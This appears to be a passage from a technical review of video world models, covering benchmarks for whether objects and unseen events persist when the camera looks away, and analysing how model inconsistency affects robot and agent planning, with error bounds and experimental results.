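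Matrix-Game 3.5 also uses Depth Anything 3 in its memory. If the network makes the same mistakes in both roles, the depth score could favour that model. The model also did best on two pixel-based measures of new views, so such a bias can't be the whole reason for its good results.

Networks that build 3D shapes from several pictures have a related fault. Paul, Kaushik and Yuille (2026), in *Can These Views Be One Scene?*, gave four such networks unrelated scenes, repeated images and random noise, and the networks could still produce detailed 3D shapes. The older program COLMAP has to find matching details before it places a camera, and it can fail visibly when there are none. Scores based on COLMAP agreed with human judgments up to four times as well as those from MEt3R, an existing metric that relies on a learned network.

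### The newest systems are missing

All three benchmarks omit the latest closed models, including World Labs' Atlas, the model in Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), and Genie 4, which became available to Google AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Genie 3, which dates from 2025, did best in *SceneMemBench*'s whole-trip test, so results from the open models that fill most of these tables may not reflect how well the best current systems perform.

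Session limits on some hosted models restrict how long testers can explore. *LongWM-Bench* has no return scores for Genie 3 because the hosted version stops after 60 seconds. Genie 4's limit of around a minute would also rule out most of the benchmark's tasks. Runway says sessions with its model have no preset length, which would make it a better candidate for a three-minute test.

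## Objects and events out of view

Most return tests give the highest score when a place looks the same as before. This is appropriate for a sofa but not for anything that should have changed in the meantime. A ball that rolls behind a wall should come out farther along, a door that the visitor opened should stay open, and a lit candle should keep burning down.

Suppose the visitor lights a candle beside the green sofa, walks round the courtyard and comes back. One model draws the candle exactly as it was, and another draws it a little shorter. The second is right, because the candle kept burning while it was out of view. But a score that compares the return frame with the original view ranks the first model higher, so a model can raise its score by leaving objects unchanged while they are out of view.

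### Three demands

A world that changes makes three separate demands on a model:

| Demand | Test item | Correct on return | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object persists | Turn away from a vase, then turn back | The same vase | No vase, or a different one |
| A change made by an action persists | Open a door in an empty house, leave and return | An open door | A closed door |
| A process continues unseen | Light a candle, leave and return | A shorter candle | A candle as tall as before |

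The model has to retrieve the door's latest state instead of its first one. Retrieval isn't enough for the candle, because no earlier frame shows it at its new height.

Choi, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *World Observer*, describe four ways models fail. An object can stay stuck in the frame as the camera turns, disappear permanently, freeze in its last visible state, or come back in a plausible but wrong state. In the first case, the object never leaves the view, so the video provides no evidence about memory.

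### Whether the object comes back

*MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 360 reference clips in which the camera turns away from something that is changing, then turns back. The clips include 196 rendered in a game engine and 164 filmed indoors, with processes such as pouring powder. Ten models each received a clip's first frame and a text prompt, and some also received the camera path.

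The main score uses SAM-3, a program that finds objects from a text description. For the n frames after the object should have returned,

score = (1/n) Σ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the program's confidence that it has found the object in frame i, or 0 if it finds nothing. HY-WorldPlay scored highest, at 0.58, followed by LingBot-World at 0.38. Real footage would probably score below 1 too, since the program is rarely certain.

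This score tests only the first demand, and does so loosely. A different mug would pass if it fitted the description, and so would an ice cube that should have melted. The score also has the stillness problem, as LTX-Video scored 0.33 because its camera barely moved and the object never left the frame.

Chen and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer yes-or-no questions about each video, including some about whether the object kept its identity, path and state. LTX-Video came first on these with 57%, again helped by its still camera, and HY-WorldPlay came second with 56%.

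### Good memory for scenes, poor memory for events

Two benchmarks score static scenes and unseen events separately. In the camera-controlled part of *MBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the camera moves until the target is out of view, waits, and retraces its path. A vision-language model then rates from 1 to 5 how far the event described in the prompt progressed while the target was out of view. A target that comes back exactly as it was gets a 1.

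To stop models from scoring well by avoiding the test, another vision-language model first checks whether each video contains the intended challenge. The final score combines the share of videos that pass this check, C, with the average score S on those videos:

M = 2SC / (S + C)

A model that scores 0.95 on the videos that pass, but passes only 20% of the time, gets 0.33.

*WorldMemBench* has 60 cases about events. Each specifies a starting state, an action and an expected next state. A vision-language model decides whether the event visibly started before the camera left, then answers eight questions about progress, persistence, the final state and physical plausibility. If the event never started, all eight answers score zero.

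In the table, "layout" measures whether details in two similar views line up as they would in one rigid scene, and "scene" measures how similar the view on return is to the first view. *MBench* tested Yume 1.5, while *WorldMemBench* cites an earlier version.

| Model | MBench: layout | MBench: events | WorldMemBench: scene | WorldMemBench: events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HY-WorldPlay | 83.9 | 49.5 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
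| Infinite-World | 74.0 | 48.0 | – | – |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 62.0 | 37.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Yume | 51.9 | 97.9 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| LingBot-World | 22.1 | 96.0 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 14.8 | 10.0 | – | – |
| Alaya-EVOKE | – | – | 0.76 | 0.71 |

HY-WorldPlay, which did well in many of the return tests, is best at static scenes in both benchmarks but poor at events. Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to models "freezing" a scene, which protects its geometry and lighting. But a model can get a good static score without freezing the scene. Alaya-EVOKE came second on five of the seven static measures in *WorldMemBench* and still did fairly well on events. Matrix-Game 2.0 did badly on both static scenes and events in *MBench*.

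HY-WorldPlay scored only 0.294 on events in *WorldMemBench*, mostly because it failed to start 41 of the 60 events, which each scored zero. That works out to about 93% of questions right for the 19 events (31.7%) it did start. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model forgets events, though 19 events are too few to show how well it remembers them.

The automatic event scores agree only moderately with people's judgements. In *WorldMemBench*, the correlation was 0.73 over 50 videos. For the six camera-controlled models in *MBench*, it was 0.54 for whether the event progressed and 0.43 for whether it did so plausibly.

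### The same process, watched and hidden

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tests whether video models continue a process while it is out of view. Its benchmark, STEVO-Bench, has 225 tasks, such as a match burning or water filling a glass. Ordinary video generators receive a prompt to block the view of the object with cardboard or a curtain, or to turn off the light, and then to reveal the object again. Camera-controlled models receive a command to look away and back. A model might fail to burn a candle down out of view simply because it can't simulate a burning candle, so the paper compares the same processes with and without the interruption.

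Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro advanced the process in 84.6% of videos when it stayed in view, but in 17.4% when it was hidden. The main results table lists an average of about 15% for the hidden condition. This is strong evidence that hiding the process causes most of the failures, since the same models can usually simulate it when it is visible.

The camera-controlled models did even worse. Among videos in which the process began and the camera looked away, Genie 3 advanced the process in 2.9%, LingBot-World in 3.4% and HY-WorldPlay in none. When a model did keep a process going, it often failed to turn the camera as commanded, so the process stayed in view. Ma and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because many of the videos used to train camera control show static 3D scenes.

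LingBot-World's 3.4% in STEVO-Bench is hard to reconcile with its 96.0 in *MBench* and 0.81 in *WorldMemBench*. STEVO-Bench is stricter because it requires the process to be still under way when the view is interrupted, and three runs of the judge must all agree that it advanced. *WorldMemBench* checks only whether the event started, so an event could finish before the camera leaves, and the model would then only have to preserve the result. The 3.4% also represents just two or three videos, because LingBot-World hid the process properly in only 35.6% of tasks. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would succeed at a new task.

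Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, using 9,600 videos from 23 models. In one item, a cat starts on a bedroom floor, the prompt says that it jumps onto the bed, and the camera turns away and back. The cat should then be on the bed. If it doesn't reappear clearly enough to judge, the benchmark records missing evidence instead of a wrong answer.

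Models tended to resume an event from the point it had reached when the camera moved away. They failed more often when something changed in place than when it moved elsewhere. Larger models did no better, at least in the one model family for which Lu and colleagues highlight the effect of size. Increasing the video model Wan from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters lowered the score for the returning object's state from 0.66 to 0.62.

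In all of these tests, a model may be able to get the answer from the prompt. A model that reads "a cat jumps onto the bed" can draw the cat on the bed at the end without having tracked it. Tests of how far a process has advanced are harder to pass this way, because the answer depends on how long the camera was pointed away.

### A memory that moves

Lillemark, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Equivariant World Models*, built a model that keeps tracking the motion of objects that are out of view. They tested it in Dynamic Block World, a square room in which coloured blocks slide at constant speed and bounce off the walls. An agent turns left or right, steps forward or stands still. The model receives the first 50 to 70 frames and the agent's later actions, and must predict what the agent will see next.

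Its memory is a grid that represents the room from above, centred on the agent. The model keeps several copies of this grid, one for each velocity that an object might have. At every step, it does the following:

1. It uses the new image to update the part of the grid that the agent can see.
2. It shifts each copy by that copy's velocity, so the record of a moving block moves too.
3. It shifts and turns all the copies to undo the agent's own movement. If the agent turns left, the grid turns right.
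4. It reads the part of the grid now in view and draws the next frame.

As an equation, with h(v) as the copy for velocity v,

hₜ₊₁(v) = Tₐ⁻¹ ψ(v) U[hₜ(v), oₜ]

Here U adds the encoded image oₜ to the memory, ψ(v) shifts the copy by one step at velocity v, and Tₐ⁻¹ undoes the agent's action a. Suppose a block slides east by one square per step and the agent looks away for five steps. If no wall is in the way, the memory's record of the block moves five squares east, even though the agent receives no image of the block during that time.

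A network with this property is called flow equivariant, meaning that when things in the world move, their records in memory move in the same way. The table compares the network's average squared pixel error with that of other models, including two that use diffusion, the method behind most video generators.

| Model | Error over 70 frames | Error over 210 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Flow equivariant model | 0.0006 | 0.0015 |
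| Without the velocity copies | 0.0076 | 0.0096 |
| Without velocity copies or correction for the agent's movement | 0.0096 | 0.0126 |
| Diffusion with a sliding window | 0.0118 | 0.0217 |
| Diffusion with a recurrent memory | 0.0226 | 0.0226 |
| DreamerV3 (recurrent) | 0.0164 | 0.0165 |

The second row is the most informative. That version still has a map that follows the agent's movement, but its objects stay where the agent last saw them, and its error over 70 frames is about 13 times higher. Squared error exaggerates some of the other gaps because it penalizes a sharp block in the wrong place more than a blur. On SSIM, the patch-based similarity score, the sliding-window model scored 0.94 over 70 frames, higher than both reduced versions (0.90 and 0.88) but lower than the full one (0.97).

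The researchers then trained probes to read the blocks' positions from each model's internal state. The probe on the flow equivariant model was right 96% of the time, while those on the two diffusion models were right less than 1% of the time. A small probe might miss positions that a diffusion model stores in a complicated form, but the diffusion models also left out blocks and added new ones in their predictions, so they probably no longer stored the positions.

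Block World suits this design unusually well because the blocks are rigid, the set of velocities is limited, and the model has exact information about how each action moves the agent. Shifting an object's record doesn't capture a change of shape, such as a candle burning down. Lillemark and colleagues list changes of shape and more realistic scenes as future work.

### Keeping a camera on everything

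Another approach is to keep everything important under observation. *LiveWorld* (2026) separates the evolution of the world from the drawing of the user's view, and assumes that only a few objects change while the background stays fixed. *Momentum*, the street-scene model discussed earlier, does not separate changing objects from a fixed background. Its first stage generates video from groups of eight cameras, each group covering every direction from one spot. Each group also receives video from a neighbouring group, so that a car leaving one junction can arrive at the next. The second stage draws the user's view from these videos. In the courtyard house, this would be like leaving cameras running in every room.

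Savov and colleagues compared this method, which uses videos as references, with a version that uses still images of the same places. Video references raised the consistency of moving objects by 130.2% in simulated towns from the training data and by 126.2% in a town that the model had never seen. The similar gains suggest that the method doesn't depend on the model having seen the town. These relative gains don't show how often a car still vanishes. The extra videos take time to generate, although several users could share them.

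Choi and colleagues generate the user's view together with a panoramic view. In simulated streets, removing the panorama made objects leave and return as they should slightly more often (0.67 instead of 0.58), but their motion while out of view matched the true motion less well (0.39 instead of 0.53). A test that only checked whether each object returned would therefore have scored the version without the panorama higher. The clips were 77 frames long, so these results don't show how well the method works over minutes.

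### When several outcomes are possible

Comparing pixels with the true video is fair in Block World because a block there has only one possible future. But a cat on the sofa might stay, jump down or leave the room while out of view. If the reference clip shows it leaving, a model that keeps it on the sofa loses points even though its video contradicts nothing. The pixel scores in *MemoBench* have this problem, as does any measure that compares hidden motion with a single recording.

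In an invented world, there isn't even a true recording. A fair test has to work out which states could follow from what the model has already shown, accept all of them, and reject the rest. If R(h, t) is the set of states that could follow history h after t unseen minutes, the returning state s passes when

s ∈ R(h, t)

Existing benchmarks approximate this set in different ways. STEVO-Bench checks only whether the change went in the right direction. This is fair to models, but it accepts a candle that burned for an hour and lost only a millimetre. Choi and colleagues compare an object's motion while out of view with its motion beforehand. Their score works for a car on a straight road but penalises a pedestrian who turns round.

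When the camera returns to an object a second time, the range of acceptable states is narrower, because the object must also be consistent with how the model drew it on the first return. Suppose a 6 cm candle can lose between 0.2 and 1.5 cm a minute, depending on the draught. After one minute out of view, any height from 4.5 to 5.8 cm is acceptable, and the model draws it at 5 cm. After another minute out of view, the model draws it at 5.5 cm. That height is within the 3 to 5.6 cm range possible two minutes after the start, but it contradicts the first return because the candle has grown since then.

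Repeating the whole test can also reveal whether the model freezes objects when they leave the view. If the cat is in exactly the same pose after each of a hundred long absences, the model is probably freezing it, even though each video is consistent on its own.

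## What inconsistency costs an agent that plans

An agent that plans with a world model chooses its actions partly based on the model's predictions. A contradiction between those predictions harms the agent's performance only if it leads to a worse choice, so the harm depends on the task and the planner as well as the model.

### How an agent plans with a world model

Suppose a robot in the north room of the courtyard house has to fetch a book from the south room. It can plan in a loop:

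1. *Propose.* The robot lists several sequences of actions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise round the courtyard.
2. *Predict.* The world model generates the outcome of each sequence.
3. *Choose.* A scoring program compares the outcomes with the goal, and the robot picks the sequence with the best score.
4. *Act.* The robot carries out the sequence, or just the first part of it.
5. *Observe.* The robot looks at its real surroundings and starts again.

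Suppose the model sometimes predicts a glass door where the north room has only a tall window onto the courtyard. Cutting straight across to the south room then looks quicker than either way round, so the robot picks that plan and finds its path blocked by the window. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that futures like this, which look plausible but don't follow from the robot's actions, have limited value for planning in a loop.

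### Errors that add up

If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, a 10-step prediction has no errors 90% of the time and a 100-step prediction 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Real errors tend to cluster, because a model that has mistaken one room for another will probably get the next few steps wrong too. At the same error rate per step, clustering leaves more long predictions free of error, but the faulty ones contain more mistakes on average.

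Small errors in position can also grow or shrink, depending on the environment. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds the error after n steps by

Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

where Δ is the largest error in one step and K is the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. With Δ = 1 cm and 50 steps, the bound is about 10 cm if K is 0.9, 50 cm if K is 1, and almost 12 metres if K is 1.1.

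### How much reward a wrong model can cost

The simulation lemma, a standard result, relates a model's prediction errors to lost reward. It compares the total reward V that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) would earn in the real environment with the total V̂ that the same policy would earn in the model. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. The total is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), which is also roughly the number of steps ahead that matter.

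Let ε_R be the largest error in a predicted reward. Let ε_T be the largest error in the next-state probabilities for any state, adding up the differences over all possible next states. The lemma says that

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a tighter version:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

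They also give an example that reaches this bound, so no tighter one is possible under the same assumptions. In the real environment, an agent stays in a rewarding room forever. In the model, the agent has a small chance at each step of falling into a room with no reward and no exit.

The table shows both bounds for a model that predicts rewards perfectly but puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next state (ε_T = 0.02).

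| Steps that matter | Highest possible total | Standard bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (γ = 0.9) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100 (γ = 0.99) | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

The standard bound grows roughly with the square of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason some methods keep their rollouts under about 10 steps.

Planning can double the loss, because the model may undervalue the best plan and overvalue the one the agent picks. With 100 steps that matter, the guarantee then allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100, which makes it nearly useless. However, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that the planner will still pick the best candidate if that candidate's true value exceeds the runner-up's by more than twice the largest prediction error.

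The lemma requires the model to have the same states as the environment and the error limit to hold in every state. If the model always predicts the wrong room behind a single door, ε_T reaches its maximum of 2 and the bound becomes useless, even if every other prediction is perfect. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a less strict version that averages the error over the states the policy visits, so an error at one door counts in proportion to how often the robot goes there.

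Jiang also doubts that accumulation is the main reason planning with learned models often fails. Developers commonly train these models to reduce the difference between predicted and true images, which doesn't guarantee a small ε_T. If a model predicts a tall window where there is a glass door, the image error is tiny because the two differ by little more than a handle, but that error decides whether the plan works. Image error is a safe guide only when similar images have similar value to the agent.

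None of these bounds directly measures global consistency. If a model's descriptions of an unchanging house contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but perfectly consistent descriptions can also be inaccurate.

### Why planners pick faulty predictions

Suppose the robot compares 20 plans, and each has an independent 5% chance of containing a false shortcut. There is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one plan contains a false shortcut, and that plan will look best because it seems shortest. With 100 plans, the chance rises to over 99%, so a more thorough search can make the problem worse. A robot that picked a plan at random would follow a false shortcut only 5% of the time, however many plans it had.

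Plans that rely on the same part of the model aren't independent. If the model draws the false glass door either in every rollout or in none, comparing more plans that pass the window doesn't make that error more likely. But when the model does draw the door, all of those plans include it, so comparing them won't expose the error.

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, tested a defence that compares plans. They studied robot models that predict both an action and the view that should follow. One of their methods combines the futures predicted for all the candidate plans and picks the plan whose predicted future is closest to the combined one. This would tend to reject a shortcut that appears in one plan out of 20, but it could also reject a correct plan that is unusually good.

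Choosing plans by consistency raised average success from 66.6% to 67.3% on one set of simulated tasks and from 90.2% to 93.0% on another. Ruan and colleagues also measured how closely each predicted view matched the real view after the robot acted. This match predicted success fairly well, scoring 0.77 and 0.88 for the two models (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But they calculated these scores only on tasks where successful attempts matched better on average, so the figures overstate how well the method would work on a new task. In the remaining tasks, failed attempts often matched better because the robot had stalled and an unchanging scene is easy to predict. The return tests for video models can also favor scenes that don't change.

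### World-in-World

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, compared world models by plugging them into the same planning loop. An agent proposes several plans, and a converter turns each one into the kind of input that the world model accepts: a text description, a camera path or a list of basic actions. The agent then scores the predicted views, acts on its choice and observes the result. There are four tasks, all in simulators:

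- *Recognition:* identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle (551 episodes).
- *Navigation:* reach the place shown in a photograph (144 episodes).
- *Questions:* explore a building and answer a question about it (184 questions).
- *Robot arm:* grasp and place objects (200 episodes).

In the recognition and question-answering tasks, the agent also uses the predicted views as evidence for its answer, so a model can help it answer without improving its route. The table shows results for an agent based on a vision-language model. "Further trained" means the researchers trained the video model on recordings of actions and the views that followed.

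| World model | Recognition | Navigation | Questions (score) | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% | 45.7 | 44.5% |
| Navigation World Model | 57.4% | 40.3% | 47.1 | – |
| SVD | 57.7% | 40.3% | 46.9 | 44.0% |
| SVD, further trained | 61.0% | 43.1% | 46.4 | 46.5% |
| Wan 2.1 | 58.3% | 38.2% | 45.7 | 44.0% |
| Wan 2.1, further trained | 62.6% | 45.1% | 48.2 | – |

World models helped most with recognition and navigation. On the robot arm, the best result was only four episodes better than using no world model. Weak agents gained more than strong ones. For example, a simple rule-based agent reached its navigation goal 2.1% of the time without a world model and 22.9% of the time with the further-trained Wan 2.1.

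Zhang and colleagues conclude that control matters more than visual quality. Wan 2.1 makes attractive videos, but it improved navigation by less than 3 points until they trained it on actions. In the recognition task, success rose with control accuracy, measured as 1 − LPIPS between the predicted view and the true one. Image quality, as rated by networks trained on human preferences, predicted success poorly.

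This measure of control also depends on whether the model draws the right scene. A model that turns the camera by exactly the right angle but draws the wrong room will score badly because the picture won't match. The finding therefore supports accurate predictions over attractive ones, but it doesn't isolate global consistency. Recognition episodes also averaged only four to six steps, which leaves little opportunity for a loop to go wrong.

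The experiment closest to a test of global consistency gave models a 360° view instead of a front view. The wider view raised SVD's navigation success from 38.2% to 43.1% but lowered Wan 2.1's from 48.6% to 45.1%. These are differences of seven and five episodes, so they may be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that converting the panorama back to an ordinary view loses detail. The experiment changed the models' field of view, which may or may not have changed their consistency.

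In this study, the agent's recognition success with the further-trained SVD rose from 53.4% to 61.0% when it compared 11 predicted futures per episode instead of about 3. False shortcuts may still have misled it in some episodes, but over this range the extra predictions helped more than they hurt.

### WorldArena

In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the same gap between appearance and usefulness in 14 models, using simulated two-armed robots. They averaged 16 measures of video quality into one score. This score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with how well the models generated training data for robots, and 0.360 with how well they planned.

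Planning works differently here than in World-in-World. The world model receives an instruction and the first frame, and predicts how the task will unfold. A second network infers the actions from the world model's internal features, and the robot carries them out. The robot follows one predicted future instead of comparing several, so this test provides little evidence about planners that search for errors.

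In the planning test, the best models succeeded only 20% of the time at adjusting a bottle and 35% at clicking a bell, compared with 77% and 66% for an ordinary robot policy. Because only six models were tested, the correlation of 0.360 has a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.91, so the true relationship could be anything from clearly negative to very strongly positive. The gap between 0.825 and 0.360 is suggestive, but developers can't use it to determine how much video quality matters for planning.

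The video score includes the stability of objects and backgrounds, but these measures compare frames within one clip. None of them tests whether a place looks the same after the camera leaves and returns.

### Grading robot policies inside a world model

Developers also use world models to test robot policies without running the robot. The policy chooses a movement, the world model generates the next camera views, and the policy responds to those. The world model's errors can build up as they do in planning and can make a bad policy look good.

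In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call one such error an interaction hallucination. The robot's gripper misses a banana, but the model shows the banana rising with the gripper, so the attempt counts as a success. Their model, ProWorld, generates several camera views along with the robot's state, such as its joint positions. They trained it partly on simulated failures to teach it what happens when a grasp misses.

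Across 12 combinations of three policies and four tasks, success rates in ProWorld correlated at 0.95 with success rates on the real robot. The correlation was 0.33 for Ctrl-World and 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano, two rival models. But ProWorld can still overstate success rates. According to the line fitted to the results, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time on the real robot would score about 19% in ProWorld, or 26% in a version trained without the simulated failures. Training on those failures raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95, so its main benefit was to reduce this inflation. ProWorld is therefore more useful for ranking policies than for deciding whether one is reliable enough to use.

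Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ProWorld on recordings from the same robot and tasks, and each attempt lasted only about 25 rounds. The correlations also depend on which policies and tasks a tester picks. In *WorldArena*, Ctrl-World's grades correlated strongly with a simulator's, but the five policies Shang and colleagues used were probably easier to rank because they were versions of one policy trained on different amounts of data. Ctrl-World overestimated success there too, as did Cosmos-Predict 2.5.

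Some of the competing models' errors were inconsistencies. After about 20 seconds, objects had disappeared and the camera views no longer agreed. But the models also differ in their training data and in whether they return the robot's state, so the comparison doesn't show how much of ProWorld's lead comes from consistency.

### The case that consistency matters little

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment. An agent may tolerate much inconsistency if it checks its surroundings often or has only a short task.

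Frequent checks limit the effect of each error, but they don't make the predictions more accurate. If the robot in the earlier example replans every 10 steps on a 100-step route, the chance that all ten predictions are free of error is still 37%, though each error affects at most 10 steps before the robot sees where it really is. If it walks to a window by mistake, it loses a few seconds and can then go around.

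This works as long as the robot can see its mistake and undo it, but it can't undo dropping a vase. The model may also draw the same false door the next time the robot plans, so a robot that keeps no record of what it found may walk back to the window.

Short tasks help because many contradictions take time to appear. A model that would fail at the fourth door on a walk around a courtyard can still work well for a robot arm picking up a banana.

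*Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and judges a world model only by whether it leads the agent to the same actions as the real environment. The paper studies language models that simulate an online shop, WebShop, and a text adventure, TextWorld. A predicted shop page can match the real page almost word for word and still leave out the one product the agent needs. On a standard measure of word overlap, pages missing the needed product scored 0.96, while pages missing irrelevant products scored 0.80, even though only the pages missing irrelevant products preserved the agent's next action.

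Their alternative uses a fixed language model as a reference agent. It calculates how likely the recorded next action a is after the real page s and after the predicted page ŝ:

reward = −|ℓ(a | ŝ) − ℓ(a | s)|

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the action. The reward is highest, at zero, when the two pages make the action equally likely. Huang and colleagues trained world models to increase it.

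To check the result, they let an agent act inside the world model and then replayed its actions in the real environment. Among the WebShop tasks that the agent Qwen3-8B could solve directly, the new training raised the share it still solved this way from 34.5% to 48.3%. That is a gain of only four tasks, because Qwen3-8B could directly solve just 29 of the 200. But the direction of the effect is fairly consistent, since the share rose in 13 of 16 combinations of agent, model and environment and stayed the same in the other 3.

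The clearest benefit of the new training was fewer false successes. On 42.5% of TextWorld tasks, the weakest agent appeared to succeed in the ordinary world model but failed in the real game. The new training cut this to 9.5%. The training made little difference to planning. Looking ahead with the ordinary world model raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on WebShop from 14.5% to 24.0%, and looking ahead with the newly trained one raised it only to 25.5%.

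Judging a model by an agent's actions makes sense when the agent and its tasks are fixed. The fresh-room model, for example, could work well for a delivery robot until its owner asks for something from the north room. As an agent takes on more goals, more of the model's errors will change at least one of its actions.

### What competence at distant goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem about agents with many goals. It says that an agent that does well enough at a wide range of long, multi-stage goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The theorem assumes several things:

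- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules don't change, and every state can lead to every other.
- The agent sees the full state and doesn't act at random.
- For every goal with up to n stages, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The proof itself needs this only for a small set of n such goals.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can then work out an estimate P̂ with

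|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a door in the courtyard house opens on 90% of attempts. The tester tells the robot to try the door 100 times, and either turn left first and then get through at most k times, or turn right first and then get through more than k times. A competent robot turns right when k is low and left when k is high, switching at around 90. The tester can therefore estimate how often the door opens from the value of k at which the robot switches, without looking inside the robot.

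For this door and a robot with δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.15 when n is 10 and 0.045 when n is 100. If each door always leads to the same room, P is either 0 or 1 and the bound is zero. A robot that met the conditions in such a house would therefore reveal exactly how the rooms connect.

The theorem also gives some support to the opposing case. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing only immediate results can perform perfectly without learning any of these probabilities. Even an agent with long-term goals can know little about rare events. With n at 100 and δ at 0.1, the error bound for an event with a probability of 0.001 is almost 0.005, several times the probability itself.

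Real agents rarely meet the theorem's conditions, but some of the conditions can be relaxed. In Richens and colleagues' experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error in the recovered model fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals, even though they failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see the full state. For agents that act partly at random, the extension requires δ below one half and gives a somewhat looser bound.

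The taxi models trained on shortest paths gave good directions but failed when forced to take detours, which shows how narrow competence can be without a map. The theorem establishes that broad competence requires an accurate model somewhere in the agent, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A robot with an inconsistent video model could still get its map from a separate, reliable record of which doors lead where. The theorem also doesn't specify how much a given amount of inconsistency reduces an agent's success.

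### The missing experiment

Measuring that loss would require an experiment that varies only global consistency and records how often the agent succeeds. None of the studies covered here does this. They compare models that differ in many ways at once, or change the input or the training.

The main difficulty is that an inconsistent model of a real house is also inaccurate, so a fair comparison has to hold the amount of error constant. A simulator could do this with, for example, a building that has ten tall windows. One model always replaces the same window with a glass door, so all its rollouts describe a single building. The other replaces each window with a door in a random 10% of rollouts, so the layout changes between rollouts. Both get 10% of window predictions wrong, and both could use the same renderer, so their image quality and camera control would be identical.

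The inconsistent model could do more harm to a planner that predicts each plan only once. If 20 plans each pass one window, there is an 88% chance that at least one prediction will contain a false door. But the inconsistent model could do less harm if the planner predicts its chosen plan a second time, because its false door would reappear in only one repeat out of ten, while the consistent model's would reappear in every repeat.

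Researchers would then need to vary the task length, how often the robot replans, and whether it has to return to a place it has left. If frequent replanning makes consistency unimportant, the robot should succeed about equally often with either model when it checks its surroundings every few steps, even on long routes with returns.
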